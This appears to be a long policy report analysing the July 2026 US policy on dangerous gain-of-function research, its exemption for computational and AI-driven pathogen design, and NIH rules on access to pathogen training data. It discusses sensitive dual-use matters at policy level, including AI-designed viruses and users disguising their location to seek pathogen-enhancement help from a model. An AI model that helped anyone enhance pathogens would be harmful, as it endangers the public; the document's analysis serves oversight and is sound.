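The panel may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, with no minimum, to find projects that should have come to it. In a negative attestation, scientists state that their work does not qualify. Everyone who applies for life sciences funding has to make an attestation, so auditing a quarter of the negative ones would be an enormous job for one panel, and the real share will probably be much smaller.

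The penalties for breaking the rules can include:

- immediate loss of current federal funding
- up to five years without federal life sciences funding, for the scientist or the whole institution
- further penalties under existing law

A violation by one scientist may count as a violation by the university. The policy specifically mentions people who deliberately submit a false negative attestation.

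The confirmation that grantees must give about their compliance includes the word "material", which links it to the False Claims Act. A false statement normally creates liability under the act only if it was material to the government's decision to pay, so a university that has given the confirmation would find it harder to argue in court that an incorrect attestation did not affect that decision.

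### Rules on research abroad

The ban on work with entities of concern covers all life sciences research, regardless of risk, and the policy defines that research to include genomics and bioinformatics. This is the only case in which the policy prohibits purely computational work. A harmless study of crop genes would be ineligible for federal funding if it took place in a country of concern.

The policy doesn't name the countries, but Huxiu reports that researchers in China will be among those barred. The Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of State, Agriculture and Health and Human Services are responsible for the list of entities, which they must review at least once a year. Funding agencies will check the names and affiliations of a project's key personnel against the list, and check again if the team changes.

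The ban covers research in a country of concern, and research anywhere else outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. As worded, it doesn't cover research by a person of concern in a US laboratory, although other research security rules may.

The funding agency must ensure that a foreign institution meets US biosafety and biosecurity standards, consulting the secretary of state as appropriate. Each agency chooses its own method, which must be based on risk, so NIH could accept a foreign laboratory that the Department of Agriculture would reject.

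### What moved out of NIH's hands

The earlier rules largely let funding agencies decide which projects needed review, and NIH director Jay Bhattacharya made this a main argument for the new policy. He compared it to letting agencies grade their own homework in a *Wall Street Journal* article, according to Huxiu.

NIH no longer makes the final decision on several matters. The panel now assesses borderline projects on behalf of all federal funders, and can examine proposals NIH thought needed no review. The Executive Office of the President, which includes OSTP, must clear every agency's plans for carrying out the policy, so NIH can't write its own instructions freely. OSTP can also audit the attestation records, receives annual reports on the projects the panel has reviewed, and must review the policy at least every four years, updating it where necessary.

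NIH still decides which proposals to fund, writes the terms of the awards, approves changes to mitigation plans, judges foreign laboratories and penalizes grantees. It also remains the main check on proposals. If a scientist, a university and NIH all overlook a problem, the panel will probably find it only if it audits the proposal's attestation. The panel may also be less independent than its name implies, because the funding agencies are responsible for establishing it and government officials will sit on it.

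### Deadlines and what NIH had published by December

The policy gives two deadlines for the same kind of guidance. Its opening section gives departments and agencies 180 days to issue implementation guidance, while a later section gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance to research institutions. The two may be compatible, because the opening section also mentions changes to the agencies' own review processes and award terms, which could take longer. In a notice to grantees, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (NOT-OD-26-101, 2026), NIH promised that it and the health department would issue guidance within 120 days.

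It is also unclear when the policy's deadlines start. They run from its "issuance", and the document is dated July 20, but Cobb counts from its release on July 28. The table below uses July 20.

| Task | Days allowed | Due | Public record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies establish the ITPRB | 90 | October 18, 2026 | No announcement or list of members found |
| Officials draw up the list of entities of concern | 120 | November 17, 2026 | No list found |
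| Agencies issue guidance to institutions | 120 (180 in the opening section) | November 17, 2026 (or January 16, 2027) | No guidance from NIH or the health department found |
| Institutions set up review entities and name contacts | 180 | January 16, 2027 | Not yet due |
| Agencies add the new terms to awards | 180 | January 16, 2027 | Not yet due |

If counted from July 28, the first three dates fall on October 26 and November 25, which have also passed. Officials have to publish the list of entities only "as appropriate", so an unpublished list may exist.

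By early December, NIH had published only the July notice on the policy, a statement from Bhattacharya and a message to grantees, NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), in which the agency promised that more would follow. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* page, which tracks new rules for the school's researchers, still listed the policy among future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The page was otherwise up to date, with NIH notices as recent as November 16. One of them gave NIH's instructions for the new White House policy on synthetic DNA, which the agency issued only eight days after that policy came out.

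Officials had already missed their 2025 deadline for the policy itself. The geneticist Bryce Nickels, who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts as a contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

The delay matters most to the scientists whose projects NIH has paused. Under NIH's notice, the suspension will end only when the agencies have issued guidance and the review system exists. Until then, potential DGOF research can be funded in principle, but a scientist with a borderline proposal has no panel to send it to. Universities have until mid-January to build committees and train their researchers, and the guidance on how to do this would have given them only two months even if it had arrived on time.

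### Arguments over the policy

In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) calls the ban the first explicit federal prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. He argues that such work can endanger American lives, and that a risk-based framework with independent assessments and strong enforcement will prevent the most dangerous research while letting useful science continue. The policy states that it doesn't forbid developing essential medical products or countermeasures against biological weapons.

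Even some people who want stricter controls are unsure that it will work this way. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter rules, thinks the ways officials could carry out the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gronvall told Reardon she thinks the policy is meant to "put a chill" on all kinds of infectious disease research.

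Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, also worries about the policy's effect on useful research but sees some merit in it. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, he describes it as a step towards making other countries meet US standards. Within the United States, he would rather the government fund safer facilities and training than risk banning research that helps prevent and treat disease.

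Several specialists in hospital infection control made similar points in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026). Shahbaz Salehi, who directs infection prevention at a California hospital, argued that ending the research removes a main defense against new diseases. Brenna Doran, a consultant, asked what gap another oversight committee would fill and who would choose its members. Bhattacharya's comparison with homework answers her first question, but the policy gives little detail on how officials will choose the panel.

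Supporters reply that critics are defending research that nobody has banned. In August 2026, W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the *Baltimore Sun* that the country needs gain-of-function research to fight future pandemics. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson writes essays for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against risky pathogen research. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson (2026) accuses them of confusing ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, and challenges them to name one diagnostic test, drug or vaccine that came from the dangerous kind. He sees the category of potential DGOF research as a strength. His earlier essay, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), argued that no list could anticipate everything biologists might do, so difficult cases will always need discussion.

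His distinction is reasonable, but it helps scientists only if officials can apply it consistently, and their record so far is not encouraging. The policy's definition of DGOF research mostly repeats the one in the 2025 executive order, under which NIH made its disputed suspensions. NIH made those decisions quickly and without an expert panel, so the new system may produce better ones. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies agree on objective, published criteria for DGOF research, which both human experts and AI systems could use in reviews. NIH could add such criteria to its guidance without waiting for a new policy.

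### The Senate's alternative

Some senators would prefer to put the review system in law. Rand Paul introduced the *Risky Research Review Act* (S.854) with Gary Peters in March 2025. It is a newer version of a bill that a committee discussed in 2024.

The bill would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board as an independent agency with nine members: five scientists from outside government, two national security experts, one biosafety expert and an executive director, who would lead the board and need Senate confirmation. Nobody who had worked for the federal government in the previous three years could join, and the president could remove members only for reasons such as neglect of duty or incapacity.

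The board's decisions on high-risk research would bind the funding agency, whereas the ITPRB can only make recommendations under the July policy. The board would also have the final say on whether a project counted as high-risk, and applicants would make their attestations under penalty of perjury.

The bill is more permissive in one respect because it contains no outright ban. The board could approve an experiment that might make a dangerous virus more transmissible if members thought the benefits justified the risk. The bill's definitions rely more on named pathogens, such as Ebola, Nipah and most influenza A viruses other than seasonal flu. They also cover any others that could probably spread uncontrollably and cause serious disease. Tuberculosis isn't on the list, so many of the projects NIH paused in 2025 would probably not need the board's approval. In September 2025, the Senate's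 homeland security committee sent the bill to the full Senate without changes.

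## The exemption for purely computational research

The national panel will review proposals to work with biological agents. A single paragraph of the July 2026 policy covers purely computational research, and it exempts nearly all of it.

### What the paragraph covers

The policy applies to proposals that include plans to create or modify a biological agent in a way that would count as DGOF or potential DGOF research, even if the plans came from in silico research. Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research* gives the firm's clients the same reading.

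Purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". The U.S. Government explicitly includes developing models and software, and using them "to design novel forms of biological agents". It could have protected routine bioinformatics, such as comparing genomes, without including design. As written, the policy lets a federally funded scientist use a computer to design an agent that it would forbid the same scientist to make.

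The paragraph ends with a promise that OSTP will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet.

The 2024 policy encouraged institutions to oversee models that could directly enable the design of a dangerous pathogen. The new policy omits that advice, so universities that review such models now do so on their own initiative. Even Wain-Hobson, whose essays argue for tighter control of pathogen research, summarizes the exemption without objecting to it.

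### How the exemption fits the definitions

The policy bars some research outright and allows other research only after the panel has reviewed it. The exemption's phrase "not prohibited" is weaker than "not covered" because it addresses only the outright ban. Read literally, it leaves open whether a computational project could count as potential DGOF research and need a review.

Parts of the policy suggest that it could cover purely computational research. Its definition of life sciences research includes genomics, proteomics and bioinformatics, so a computational biologist who applies for a federal grant has to evaluate the project and sign an attestation like everyone else. The evaluation must consider "informational" risks. The serious harm that the policy is meant to prevent can also include an information hazard, and a computer file can be one.

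But both DGOF and potential DGOF research are defined as research "with a biological agent". A sequence stored on a disk can't infect anyone, so it is hard to call it an agent even under the policy's broad definition. Without an agent, a project falls outside both categories, however dangerous its information might be. On this reading, an information hazard matters only for laboratory projects, such as an experiment whose published results would help someone else repeat it.

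This is probably what officials meant, because they contrast purely computational work with the cases in which "this policy applies". On this reading, the exemption mostly confirms what the definitions already imply. One could still argue that research "with" an agent includes research about one. The exemption would then matter much more and might leave the panel's review in place. The phrase "on an infectious agent" in the 2025 executive order raised a similar question.

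NIH could clarify in its guidance which projects count as purely computational, but none of the implementing notices on its biosafety policy page deals with computational work. Until NIH does so, a careful university would record why it judged a project to be purely computational, because the panel can audit negative attestations.

### Five cases

Suppose the laboratory from the previous section uses AI to study whether a virus could become resistant to a new antibody drug. The table shows how the policy would treat five versions of the project if it were federally funded.

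| What the laboratory does | Status |
|---|---|
| Trains a model on viral sequences | Free, once the scientist has signed an attestation |
| Uses the model to design resistant variants and keeps them on the computer | Free |
| Proposes to build the variants | Prohibited if DGOF research, reviewed if potential DGOF research, otherwise free |
| Trains the model with a partner working in a country of concern | Prohibited |
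| Runs experiments to produce training data | Prohibited, reviewed or free, depending on what the laboratory makes |

The exemption explicitly covers the development of models, so it applies to training the model regardless of which viruses the sequences come from or how capable the scientists expect the model to be.

Designing the variants is exempt for the same reason, though resistance to a useful treatment is one of the seven outcomes the policy is meant to prevent. If the laboratory studied the same question in live virus, the work could go to the national panel. The laboratory could probably also publish its designs. In a short official summary of the policy, the U.S. Government says it does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research, although it also lists "safeguarding knowledge related to high-risk experiments" among the policy's aims.

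The exemption ends when the scientists propose to build the variants. They would struggle to argue that resistance was an unlikely accident, because research that "seeks" one of the seven outcomes meets the first test for DGOF research even if it is unlikely to succeed. The decision would then depend on how much harm a resistant virus could do to society. If the reviewers thought the project was only potential DGOF research, it would need a recommendation from a panel that does not yet appear to exist.

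By contrast, a proposal to build the bacteriophages that researchers designed with the Evo models would almost certainly be free of oversight. The phages do fit the definition of a biological agent, which covers microbes that can kill any "living organism", including bacteria. But it is hard to imagine a virus that kills ordinary laboratory bacteria having significant negative consequences for society.

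The laboratory could also complete the designs with federal money and then ask a private foundation to pay for building them, which the policy doesn't forbid. If that work counted as DGOF or potential DGOF research, the university would have to report it to its main federal funder. A company without federal money could build the published designs without reporting anything.

The project with the foreign partner is prohibited even though the same work is unrestricted in the United States. *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research* (West and Bohn, 2025) lists the countries of concern named in the 2024 policy: North Korea, Iran, Russia, China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Syria and Venezuela. The list for the July 2026 policy may differ.

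The ban depends on who takes part in the research, not on what the model can do. If the US laboratory trained the model alone and posted the weights online, the partner could download them. Companies that keep their models on their own servers can try to exclude users by country, but this doesn't always work. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. The Congressional Research Service adds that these users were working scientists and that Anthropic did not accuse them of intending harm.

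Working with a partner in another country might still delay a computational project. The exemption covers only prohibitions, so the project could need the threat assessment that applies in countries with inadequate oversight.

The policy treats experiments that produce training data like any other laboratory work. For example, the scientists might make many versions of a viral protein and measure which ones the antibody still recognizes. If they use isolated proteins that can't cause disease, the policy probably doesn't restrict the work. If they put the changes into a live virus, they could need the panel's review or be unable to get federal funding. The university's biosafety committee would normally also review work with modified viruses.

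Once a laboratory has recorded its measurements, other scientists can train models on them without any review under the policy. Reviewers consider what the laboratory might create and have no particular reason to ask what a model might learn from the results.

### The group that will monitor AI and biology

The policy doesn't specify which agencies will belong to the OSTP group, when the group should first meet, or whether it must publish anything, and it gives the group no deadline. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the group had met or released any findings.

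The AI group is easy to confuse with two other groups in the same document. One is a working group on further measures against risky research, including privately funded work. The other, which the Executive Office of the President will lead, coordinates the agencies' plans for carrying out the policy. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* describes the AI group as a new oversight body that will review how scientists use the technology. This seems to overstate the group's role, because its only stated task is to monitor, and it has no power to stop or even examine a particular project.

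The group may also be short of staff. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, which summarizes a *Washington Post* article, reports that about 30 specialists worked on biosecurity at the White House at the end of the Biden administration. It says the Trump administration now relies on a handful of people, including a part-time RAND employee, two CIA employees and an Air Force physician. Other agencies could lend the group experts, so White House staffing alone isn't enough to judge how well it could work.

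The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) proposes an "if-then" approach to monitoring that such a group could use, in which officials decide beforehand how they will respond to a particular advance. In one example from the Academies' April 2025 workshop, if a model could design a new pathogen with high accuracy, experts would review it before publication. Diane DiEuliis of the National Defense University recommended starting with the outcomes to prevent and working backwards to the points at which information becomes dangerous. Without thresholds like these, the OSTP group could notice an alarming development and have no agreed response. The group might still influence the next version of the policy, since officials reviewing the policy must consider new technology.

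### The case for leaving computational work alone

The policy doesn't explain the exemption, but the main reasons for it appear in the scientific debate. The most basic is that someone still has to physically make what has been designed. The workshop's official record, the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), notes that computational work "typically does not present standalone risks". The concern is that its results could be combined with other tools and turned into physical material, which many participants thought was difficult.

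The bacteriophage experiment is the best available test of this argument. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, used the Evo models to design phages, 16 of which worked and killed *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The team built roughly 300 designs, so about one in 20 worked.

The team worked under favorable conditions. Besides starting from a well-studied phage, it tuned its model on about 15,000 genomes, according to *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, an interview with the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* describes the new viruses as more than 90% similar to existing phages. A team trying to design a virus that infects people would have less data and a much more complicated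 host.

Still, a success rate of one in 20 is quite high if testing is cheap. At the workshop, Roger Brent of the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center pointed out that a design tool can be useful without being completely accurate. Lynda Stuart, co-chair of the Academies' study, agreed. According to the National Academies, she thought filtering designs mattered more than producing them, because a good filter reduces laboratory work. Filtering is also computational, so advances in computation could gradually weaken the protection that the laboratory step provides.

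A related argument is that the models aren't yet good enough to worry about. According to *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, AI models had limited ability to model and predict how pathogens cause disease. Stuart said that AI can design molecules well because the task is fairly simple and examples are plentiful, but that the data needed to design a highly transmissible virus do not exist. Gigi Gronvall added that the harm a virus does depends partly on its host. The H5N1 flu virus, for example, appears to be more lethal in cats than in people. Kaelber, a bioengineer, wrote in October 2026 that AI can help alter known viruses but can't invent new ones from scratch or replace laboratory supplies.

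The Academies' study and workshop came before the phage genomes, which extended what AI could write from single molecules to complete, working viruses. The genomes did not show that AI can predict how a virus will behave in people. But Stuart herself expected models to improve as scientists produced more data, and an exemption with no expiry date does not allow for that improvement.

Supporters of openness also argue that the same models help with defense. Stuart described how quickly scientists can now design small proteins that block a target, which could speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. She warned that leaving certain data out of a model might make it less useful for this purpose, while a determined attacker could retrain it with other data. Kenneth Oye of MIT noted that restricting knowledge also keeps it from the journal editors and biosafety officers who have to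 judge whether research is dangerous. During the Cold War, an Academies committee considered whether to restrict physics research that might help Soviet missile builders, and concluded that the country would be safer through open scientific achievement than through secrecy.

Finally, rules on software are hard to enforce. Steinn Sigurðsson, an astronomer who helps run a large online archive of scientific papers, told the workshop that restricting information usually only delays its spread. This is a good argument against policing every computer in the world, but NIH could review only the models it funds, as it does with laboratory work. Scientists can also move dangerous experiments to private or foreign laboratories, and officials have not exempted experiments for that reason.

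### The case against the exemption

Critics of a hands-off approach point out that information can be harmful before anyone builds anything. Sean Ekins, who runs a drug-discovery company, gave the workshop an example from chemistry. For a conference presentation, he and his colleagues used their company's AI model to design molecules similar to known chemical weapons, to see if they could. Their later article about the work went online by mistake and was freely available for a month. People who wanted to design chemical weapons then contacted Ekins, and he refused to help them.

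Ekins had no training in dual-use issues and had not assessed the risks. Nobody could make him do so because, he said, "I own my own company, so I am the oversight." The July 2026 policy would not have changed this even without the exemption, since the project involved chemicals and a private company. But the episode undermines the assumption that a project is harmless until it reaches a laboratory.

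Some computational research involves no biological design to synthesize. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory described simulations in which large numbers of virtual people move around, meet and infect one another. One of them, EpiCast, models the spread of respiratory diseases, and officials used such simulations during the COVID-19 pandemic. They can also show how public health measures might fail. Del Valle worried that others could misuse them, especially because most journals require scientists to publish their models or code. The main argument for the exemption, that someone must still synthesize a design, doesn't apply to such simulations. That doesn't mean they should need approval, since health agencies rely on them.

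The laboratory step may also be less of an obstacle than it was. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to solve practical laboratory problems, AI models scored 45% in 2025 and expert virologists scored 22% in their own specialties, according to the notes to the Moulange interview. A written test is easier than an experiment, and the randomized study of novices found no significant benefit from AI in the laboratory. But SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND later examined the study's transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. If this was part of the reason the novices did poorly, better models could help them more.

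Critics also worry about who builds the designs. The policy assumes that officials can step in when a computational project becomes a physical one, but that works only if whoever builds the design has federal funding. A private laboratory or a group in another country might build it without such funding. The November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA covers only some buyers, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it places duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on developers of design tools.

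Supporters of the exemption could reply that this is a gap in the rules on building things and that officials should fix it there, since a funding condition on computational work wouldn't affect private designers either. The reply is convincing for a company that designs and builds its own molecules. It is weaker for a federally funded model that its developers then publish, because the grant may be the government's only chance to influence it.

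In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026), a RAND biologist who previously worked at OSTP, treats the phage genomes as a reason to act before the danger becomes undeniable and calls for several layers of defense. Her argument depends on whether officials could introduce rules quickly enough once a model could design a pandemic virus, not on whether today's models can. The 15 months it took to replace the 2024 policy suggest that officials would struggle.

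### Reviewing models before anyone trains them

The most detailed proposal for an alternative comes from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) argues that institutions and funders should review the small number of potentially dangerous biological AI models before anyone trains them. Testing a finished model and adding safeguards costs more, and by then its developers are under pressure to publish.

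They think this would be easier for biological models than for general-purpose AI. A chatbot may pick up dangerous knowledge that its developers never meant it to learn, but scientists often build a biological model for a specific purpose and describe that purpose in their grant proposal. EVEScape, for example, predicts which mutations could help a virus evade the immune system. Vaccine developers can use such predictions to prepare for new variants, but the predictions could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. NIH could recognize both possibilities before funding a similar model, but the July 2026 policy does not require it to consider either.

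Under the proposal, a project would need a review if its developers could reasonably expect the model to have a worrying capability, or if they planned to train it on sensitive data about pathogens. The reviewers would then consider questions such as:

- how serious the capability is and how many pathogens it applies to
- how likely the model is to have it, and whether existing public models already do
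- how openly the developers plan to share the model
- what the model would contribute to public health, and whether a safer approach could achieve the same thing

If the risks were too high, the reviewers could recommend leaving out some of the data, limiting who may use the model or, as a last resort, not building it. They could also ask developers for if-then commitments, such as agreeing to limit access to approved users if tests showed that the model could predict successful variants of viruses absent from its training data.

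RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, developed an index that rates biological AI tools by how much they could help someone cause harm. They rated about 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Hanke and colleagues cite the index as evidence that most biological models pose no substantial risk. The two findings are compatible, and together they favor a narrow review that concentrates on the most capable models. RAND's first recommendation was that funders and developers use the ratings before they fund or build a tool. But RAND designed the ratings for finished models, and Hanke and colleagues caution that nobody has established how well they work on proposals.

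That is a serious limitation, because a model's abilities are hard to predict before it exists, especially if it is meant for many tasks. Hanke and colleagues acknowledge several others. Experts disagree about what developers can "reasonably" anticipate. Scientists would have to flag their own projects and might not do so if they could lose a grant. Few people understand AI, biology and national security well enough to carry out the reviews, and slow or inconsistent decisions could lead developers to move to places with weaker oversight. Hanke and colleagues therefore suggest making the reviews voluntary at first and compulsory only if trials show that they work.

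Other funders have gone only a little further than the United States. In 2025 UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, listed the use of AI and other predictive technologies in pathogen and toxin research as a possible source of misuse. Its funding terms require scientists to consider misuse, and it encourages them to seek independent advice. NTI runs a compact whose members have promised to review projects for biological risks before funding them, but its guidance on these reviews did not yet apply to computational work.

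Some support also comes from virology. According to Homeland Security News Wire, Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey proposed in *Nature* in 2026 that policies on dual-use research should reflect the risks of new technologies, including AI. They also asked policymakers to recognize the wider benefits of genetically modifying viruses. Their position is more general than the Johns Hopkins proposal. Someone could accept it and still prefer closer scrutiny of laboratory work that uses AI designs, which the July 2026 policy already requires.

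Hanke and colleagues published their proposal on June 1, 2026, and suggested that the US government adopt it through the policy that officials were then writing to replace the 2024 one, or through NIH's effort to modernize its biosafety rules. Within three months, officials had released the new policy with its exemption, and NIH had published a draft that covered only laboratories. Neither document would prevent NIH from reviewing models in some other way. The exemption only limits what the July 2026 policy prohibits, so NIH could still make a risk review an ordinary condition of its grants for biological AI.

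## Rules on the data used to train biological models

NIH runs some of the databases that developers use to train biological AI models, and it sets data-sharing rules for the scientists it funds. It can decide who gets certain data and what they must agree to, which gives it influence over training data, a stage the July 2026 policy mostly leaves alone. NIH currently uses this power to protect the privacy of research participants. Its data rules contain no similar controls on data about dangerous pathogens.

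### Sharing as the default

The main rule is NIH's Data Management and Sharing Policy, which took effect in 2023. Scientists who apply for NIH funding for a project that will generate data must submit a plan for managing and sharing the data. NIH expects them to share as much of it as is appropriate. Once NIH approves a plan, following it becomes a term of the award. Failing to do so may affect NIH's later funding decisions, according to the University of Kentucky's *Final NIH Policy for Data Management and Sharing*.

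NIH (2026) shortened the data-sharing plans that applicants submit in February, after reviewing more than 1,100 of them and finding that many were too long. Applicants now answer a few mostly yes-or-no questions, beginning with whether there will be "maximum appropriate sharing" of the data behind their findings. Anyone who answers no has up to 300 words to explain the ethical, legal or technical reasons. No question is about misuse, though one is about the privacy of human participants. A virologist who thought some measurements were too dangerous to publish could presumably give that as an ethical reason, but would have to raise it without being asked.

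Since October 2026, scientists have no longer needed NIH's permission to change an approved plan. They report changes in their regular progress reports. A laboratory that becomes worried about its data can therefore restrict it immediately. It can also publish data it had planned to restrict, and NIH will find out afterwards.

GenBank, NIH's public archive of DNA and RNA sequences, includes the genomes of many viruses that infect people. Anyone can download its contents without applying for access. NIH has no agreement with these users, so it has no terms to enforce if one of them trains a model on the sequences.

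### How controlled access works

NIH restricts access to detailed genetic data about individuals because a genome can reveal who someone is and which diseases they may develop. It releases these data through controlled-access repositories, such as the database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP). For example, a company that wants to train a model on dbGaP genomes from people with heart disease must first request access.

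When a company requests controlled-access data, the request has to come from a senior researcher with a permanent job there, not a student or postdoctoral researcher. NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025) tells repositories to reject requests from personal email addresses. The researcher describes the project's objectives, design and planned analysis, and explains how the project fits any limits on the use of the data, such as those in the participants' consent forms. An official who can legally bind the company must also sign. If the company has a university partner, the partner normally has to submit a matching request.

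A committee of NIH staff then approves or rejects the request. Approval lasts up to 12 months, after which the company must renew it or close the project.

In return for the data, the company accepts an agreement called the Data Use Certification. It promises NIH that it will:

- use the data only for the approved project
- not try to identify the participants
- not pass the data, or anything derived from it, to people outside the approved request without NIH's permission
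- report any breach within 24 hours, and send a detailed account within three business days

NIH can cut off a violator's access to all the datasets covered by its genomic data rules. These terms apply even to companies that have never received a grant.

Since January 2025, users of NIH's controlled-access data have had to attest that their institution meets NIST SP 800-171, a demanding federal standard for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. Users outside the United States can meet an equivalent international standard instead. In April 2025, NIH barred institutions in countries of concern from its controlled-access repositories (NIH, 2025), and in September it ordered the repositories to adopt common security and access rules by February 2026.

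When the project ends, the company must destroy its copies of the data and anything derived from them. It may keep an encrypted copy of the minimum it needs to support published results or meet legal requirements, but it can't use that copy to answer a new research question without applying again.

The agreement also lets NIH reject a request or end a project that it thinks has significant potential to harm the participants or US national security. Users who learn of such potential must tell NIH within 24 hours. NIH therefore already claims the power to withhold data for security reasons, but only data in these repositories.

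### Models trained on human genomes

Developers promise to destroy the data, but a model can memorize parts of what it was trained on. Someone who has the model may therefore be able to extract information about the participants even after the developer deletes the original files.

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NOT-OD-25-081, released March 28, 2025) treats a generative model trained on controlled-access data, including its weights, as derived data. Approved users may train such a model if NIH has approved that use, but they may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users. They must delete it when the project closes, although they can ask to renew an expiring project to keep using the model. Users also break their agreement if they paste controlled-access data into a public AI tool.

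NIH called the restriction a temporary pause two months later, in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). NIH asked how to prevent models from memorizing and leaking data, and took comments until July 16, 2025. It promised further guidance but does not appear to have published any by early December 2026, so the pause has lasted more than 20 months.

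NIH already limits the release of some biological models. A scientist who trains a generative model on controlled-access human genomes can't post the weights online. NIH's data rules don't restrict the release of a model trained on viral genomes from GenBank, even if it could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

NIH restricts the model trained on human data to protect the privacy that research participants were promised and that the developer signed an agreement to respect. A model can be dangerous without leaking any of its training data, so the techniques for preventing leaks that NIH asked about in 2025 would do little to prevent misuse. NIH also couldn't simply extend the notice to viral data, because people who download open data haven't signed an agreement. It would first have to put some pathogen data under controlled access or make the restriction a condition of its grants.

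NIH (2025) has since proposed rules that focus even more on human data. The December 2025 proposal would require controlled access for 11 types of human data, including genomes, health records and scans of the face or head, and would exempt research that produces only nonhuman data. NIH also proposed removing nonhuman genomes from its 2014 Genomic Data Sharing Policy. They would still fall under the general data-sharing policy, so the change would probably have little effect on pathogen data, but it would leave NIH with even less basis for controlling access to it. NIH accepted comments until March 2026 and published them in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). It does not appear to have adopted a final version.

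### Five levels for pathogen data

The most developed proposal for controlling pathogen data is *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026), by researchers at Fordham, RAND, Johns Hopkins, Oxford and Stanford. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it. The name imitates the biosafety levels for laboratories, but the two scales are unrelated, so an experiment in a biosafety level 3 laboratory doesn't necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

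| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of who uses the data |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that might cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Proof of the user's identity |
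| BDL-3 | How viruses that are likely to infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance |

Data in BDL-1 is mostly genetic sequences and protein structures. The higher levels depend mainly on functional data, meaning measurements of what a virus or one of its parts does. The laboratory from the previous section would produce functional data if it tested which versions of a viral protein an antibody still recognizes. Those results would probably belong in BDL-3, or in BDL-4 if the virus came from a family that could cause a human pandemic.

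Security measures would increase with each level. From BDL-1 upwards, the data provider would keep logs and look for unusual behavior, such as a user suddenly downloading far more than normal. BDL-2 would add physical security keys and hidden marks that help officials trace leaked files.

At BDL-3 and BDL-4, scientists would bring their code to a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system that holds the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. England's OpenSAFELY system already lets researchers analyze health records this way. For the most hazardous data, the proposal would also bar scientists from removing the weights of models they had trained there, which is similar to NIH's current rule for human genomes.

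Some of this technology isn't ready. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing research environments have not handled large AI training runs, that it is hard to make hidden marks survive editing, and that keeping data masked throughout a research project may be impossible. The approval process and the secure environments would therefore have to provide most of the protection at first.

### Does withholding data make models less capable?

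The proposal assumes that a model can't easily acquire a dangerous ability without the relevant data. Models whose developers deliberately left data out provide some evidence for this. ESM3 performed noticeably worse on tests involving viruses when its developers excluded viral proteins from its training. Evo 2, which was trained without data on viruses that infect complex organisms, was poor at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function.

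Evo 2 improved modestly when some of Bloomfield's co-authors gave it the kind of data its developers had left out, and Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering by developers isn't enough by itself. This strengthens the argument for controlling the data at its source, since excluding data from one model protects little if everyone else can still get it.

But all of these tests used sequences, which mostly belong in BDL-1. None of them shows how much functional data adds, although the strictest controls are meant for that data. The reasoning behind the higher levels is that cells and organisms are too complicated for a model to predict from a genome alone how a virus will spread or how sick it will make people. This is plausible, but Bloomfield and colleagues present it as an assumption that still needs testing. They point out that some models already predict from sequences alone how well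 viruses will function, and cite the phage genome project as an example.

If sequences turn out to be enough, the framework would need major changes. It would also be much harder to fix, because so many sequences are already public in GenBank.

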